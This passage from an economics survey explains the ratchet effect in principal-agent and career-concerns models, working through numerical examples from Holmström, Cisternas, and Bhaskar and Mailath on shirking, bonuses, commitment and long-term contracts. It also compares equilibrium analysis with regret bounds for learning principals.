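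If a low-cost worker accepts an offer that reveals its type, the firm will pay it barely more than 1 in each of the last two rounds. If it refuses and passes for a high-cost worker, the firm will pay 3, and the worker will make a profit of 2 in each of those rounds. The first offer therefore has to be at least 5 to make revealing its type worthwhile. But a high-cost worker would accept that offer too and quit when the pay fell, so no first-round offer attracts only the low-cost worker.

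Bhaskar and Mailath (2018), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, place Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) in this tradition and cite Laffont and Tirole's 1988 proof that a principal without long-term commitment generally cannot get every type of agent to reveal itself when there is a continuous range of types. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, find that the firm offers both types of worker the same contract when both sides are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive.

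Competition for workers can weaken the ratchet effect. In a laboratory experiment, Charness and his co-authors observed substantial ratchet effects without this competition and almost none with it. Competition between firms to sell their products weakens the effect less reliably. *On the Ratchet Effect with Product Market Competition* (Bisceglia and Piccolo, 2025) finds, in a two-period model, that an industry's total output need not rise even after some firms have learned their agents' costs.

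Rising targets are evidence of a ratchet effect only if good performance makes the next target seem harder to meet. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024), a study of managers surveyed every year from 2011 to 2019, finds strong evidence that firms raised targets after good performance, but it rejects the ratchet hypothesis on this test.

### A ratchet without a secret

A ratchet effect can arise even when the agent doesn't know its own type. In the continuous-time model of *Two-Sided Learning and the Ratchet Principle* (Cisternas, 2018), a long-lived player and a market start with the same belief about a hidden quantity that changes over time. Both learn about it from a noisy public signal, which the player can influence. Cisternas looks for equilibria in which the player's action depends only on the market's current belief, and gives conditions under which a differential equation describes them.

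The ratchet comes from the market's expectations. A surprisingly good signal raises the market's estimate of the player's ability, so the market expects better signals in future. If players with better reputations usually work harder, it also expects more effort. The player has to meet these higher expectations to keep their new reputation.

One can see the size of the effect in a simple example of career concerns. Let p be the market's estimate of a worker's ability, which is well above zero and drifts at random without a trend. Each unit of unexpected output raises p by λ. The worker earns p²/2 a year, so a better reputation is worth more to someone who already has a good one. Effort costs a²/2 a year, and the discount rate is r. If the market expects s more effort for each extra unit of p, the worker's best effort along the equilibrium path is

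a = λp / [r + λ(1 + s)]

The numerator is the immediate gain from one unit of output. That unit raises the market's estimate by λ, and each unit of the estimate is worth p a year. The denominator is the rate at which this gain loses value through discounting, the market's correction of its estimate of ability, and the market's higher expectation of effort (the λs term).

In equilibrium the market's expectation must be right, so a must equal s times p. With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, this gives s ≈ 0.57, and a worker with p = 1 chooses an effort of 0.57. If the market expected the same effort at every reputation, s would be 0 and the worker would choose 0.83. The ratchet therefore reduces the worker's effort by about a third. Where the market expects less effort from players with better reputations, s is negative and the incentive gets stronger.

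In Holmström's model, wages rise linearly with the manager's estimated ability, so the manager's effort doesn't depend on reputation and this ratchet doesn't arise. Cisternas contributes an analysis of nonlinear payoffs and applies it to career concerns, monetary policy and earnings management, where a firm influences the profits it reports.

### Making the job look hard

Bhaskar and Mailath study a principal that pays for results when neither side knows how hard the job is. The principal offers a new contract each round and has all the bargaining power, so it pays just enough to keep the agent. The principal doesn't see the agent's effort, and the agent is risk-averse.

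These chances of success come from one of their numerical examples:

| | Agent works | Agent shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy job | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Hard job | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Working raises the chance of success by 1/4 on either job. If the effort lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit, then in a single round the bonus, meaning the extra utility the agent gets from success over failure, must be at least 4 units for the agent to work.

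Now suppose there are two rounds, and both sides start out thinking that the job has a 50% chance of being easy. The principal expects the agent to work, but the agent secretly shirks in round 1:

| Result of round 1 | Principal's estimate that the job is easy | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Failure | 1/3 | 2/5 |

The agent is more optimistic than the principal after either result, because it knows that it didn't try. The principal sets the round 2 contract so that an agent with the principal's beliefs would be just willing to stay. A more optimistic agent expects to succeed more often, and so expects to gain from staying. In this example, its expected gain equals the difference between the two estimates, which is 1/15 in both rows. An investor becomes too pessimistic in the same way as the principal when an entrepreneur secretly diverts research funds.

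Shirking in round 1 therefore saves the agent 1 in effort and earns it another 1/15 later. To deter this, the principal must raise the first bonus from 4 to 4 × (1 + 1/15), or about 4.27. The agent then works, and the principal's beliefs stay correct.

### Why the problem grows with the length of the job

The extra incentive might level off in a long relationship. As results accumulate, both sides learn how hard the job is, so one secret lapse changes the principal's beliefs less.

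But the bonuses themselves keep the problem going. A lead in optimism is worth more to the agent when the bonus is larger. The penultimate round needs a larger bonus than the last one, which makes shirking in the round before it more tempting, which requires a larger bonus there, and so on. In this example, the growth in the bonuses exactly makes up for the fading difference in beliefs. If both sides currently think that the job has a 50% chance of being easy and t rounds remain, including the current one, the bonus has to be

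4 × [1 + (t − 1)/15]

| Rounds remaining | Bonus needed now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.27 |
| 16 | 8.00 |
| 31 | 12.00 |

Bhaskar and Mailath prove more generally that the agent's future gain from shirking rises at least in proportion to the number of rounds remaining. This always holds when there are only two possible results, as long as the agent's outside options don't depend too much on what people learn. In one case where results are very informative about the job, they also show that the total gain from shirking once would never exceed a fixed limit if the principal kept offering ordinary one-round contracts.

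Large bonuses are expensive because the principal must compensate the agent for the risk. If this risk premium rises with the square of the bonus, a premium of 0.1 in the last round would be 0.4 with 16 rounds left and 0.9 with 31. For an agent with logarithmic utility, the lower bound on expected wages grows exponentially with the time remaining. In a long enough relationship, the principal therefore does better by paying a flat wage in some rounds and letting the agent shirk.

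Bhaskar and Mailath find that the best pattern of effort can be more complicated than shirking early and working later. The agent profits from its optimism only in rounds where the principal pays for effort. If a long period of shirking will follow round 1, the agent gains little later from a lapse in round 1, so effort in that round is cheap again. In their example, with a new principal each round and a 65% initial chance that the job is easy, the first principal pays for effort if the game lasts one, two or four rounds, but not if it lasts three or five.

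### Why Holmström's manager works harder instead

The manager in Holmström's model and the agent in Bhaskar and Mailath's both influence what others believe, but in opposite directions, because different parties benefit from a good reputation. Holmström's employers compete, so the manager gets the value of looking able. In Bhaskar and Mailath's model, the principal keeps that value, because what the principal learns is mainly about this job and does little to improve the agent's outside offers.

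Their model can produce either effect. Suppose the hidden quantity is the agent's ability, and other employers would give the agent Λ more utility per round if it were known to be able than if it were known not to be. In the two-round example, secret shirking now changes the agent's later payoff by (1 − Λ)/15. Shirking still brings a later gain if Λ is below 1, but if Λ is above 1, the agent loses more in outside offers than it gains from its optimism, so the first bonus can be below 4. Once Λ reaches 16, the agent will work in round 1 even for a flat wage.

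### Would a long-term contract solve the problem?

In the example with unknown job difficulty, suppose the principal promises a bonus of 4 in every round and never changes the base pay, and the agent agrees to stay. A failure then no longer leads to easier terms, so the agent gains nothing by making the job look hard.

The agent's promise to stay matters too. After a failure in round 1, the agent thinks the job is probably hard and expects to lose 1/6 of a unit of utility in round 2 if the terms stay the same. If it is free to leave, the principal can raise the base pay in round 2 by 1/6 and lower it in round 1 by the same amount. The agent then has no reason to quit, and its total expected payoff is still zero. With more rounds, the early pay cut would have to be larger. This could hurt a risk-averse agent and be impossible for one with no savings.

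The growing bonuses in this example therefore come from the principal's freedom to revise its terms, not from learning alone. The same issue arose in earlier work on the classical ratchet effect. According to Bhaskar and Mailath, Lazear argued in 1986 that strong enough incentives could overcome the effect without losing efficiency, but Gibbons showed a year later that this argument relied on an unstated assumption of long-term commitment.

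Without commitment, strong incentives can also lead the agent to work too hard. In *The ratchet effect* (Bhaskar and Roketskiy, 2023), the agent can choose any level of effort, not just whether to work. The large bonus that stops the agent from shirking also makes overwork attractive, because the agent can earn more today and quit if the firm then decides that the job is easy and demands too much. As a result, the firm cannot get the agent to choose any fixed effort between the minimum and the maximum in the first round. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, an earlier working paper by Bhaskar, finds that long-term commitments make this possible.

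Commitment also changes whether better information is useful. Jovanovic and Prat, in *Dynamic Incentive Contracts Under Parameter Uncertainty*, find that more precise information about the agent's quality improves the combinations of payoffs the two sides can reach under long-term contracts and worsens them under round-by-round contracts. Holmström's model shows one way the worsening can happen. If employers know more about the manager to begin with, so that their initial uncertainty about ability has only a quarter of the noise's variance, a unit of output raises their estimate by 1/5 instead of 1/2. The manager's effort in the two-round example then falls from 0.45 to 0.18, and the surplus from that effort falls from 0.35 to 0.16.

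Long-term contracts may not always work. A promise not to use new information is a drawback when that information would help the two sides decide what to do, for example whether to abandon a job that turns out to be hard. The principal must also keep to the original terms, even when it would gain by changing them.

### Low regret and low welfare

In Holmström's model, players can do as well as possible for themselves and still lose welfare in every round. The manager chooses its best effort given how employers set wages, and employers pay what the manager's output is worth on average. But when ability never changes, the manager's effort eventually falls towards zero, and the pair loses close to 0.5 a round compared with efficient effort. Welfare regret therefore grows linearly, reaching close to 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

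This is consistent with the bound from Scheid and colleagues, which guarantees low welfare regret when both players have low regret. Their principal sees the agent's action and can pay for it directly. Holmström's employers can't see effort or pay for results, so the options either side would normally measure its regret against don't include the efficient outcome.

The choice of benchmark matters in Bhaskar and Mailath's model too. A principal that offers the cheapest bonus each round has no regret compared with other round-by-round contracts, but with 16 rounds remaining it has to pay twice the bonus it would need if it could commit. Equilibrium analysis measures how much the lack of commitment and the agent's temptation to manipulate cost the principal, even though the agent never gives in to that temptation. Most of the regret bounds for games with payments instead assume that the agent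 isn't manipulating the principal's learning.

Equilibrium models assume a lot of knowledge. Bhaskar and Mailath's principal knows the cost of effort, the agent's attitude to risk and every chance of success in the table, but not which row applies. Their theorem doesn't estimate how long a principal would take to learn everything else by trial, or how much it would lose while learning. The regret bounds for BELGIC and for Liu and Ratliff's algorithm provide these estimates, without a common prior and for any average rewards within the allowed range.

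Mistaken assumptions can also go unnoticed. In Holmström's model of a manager with changing ability, effort settles at 0.82. If effort really costs the manager twice as much as employers think, it will settle at only 0.41. Employers still subtract 0.82 from output, so they come to underrate the manager's ability by 0.41 on average. They overestimate effort by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in the wage, which ends up matching the manager's output. Employers would have little regret about the wage, and they could not discover from any record of output, however long, that they had misjudged the manager.
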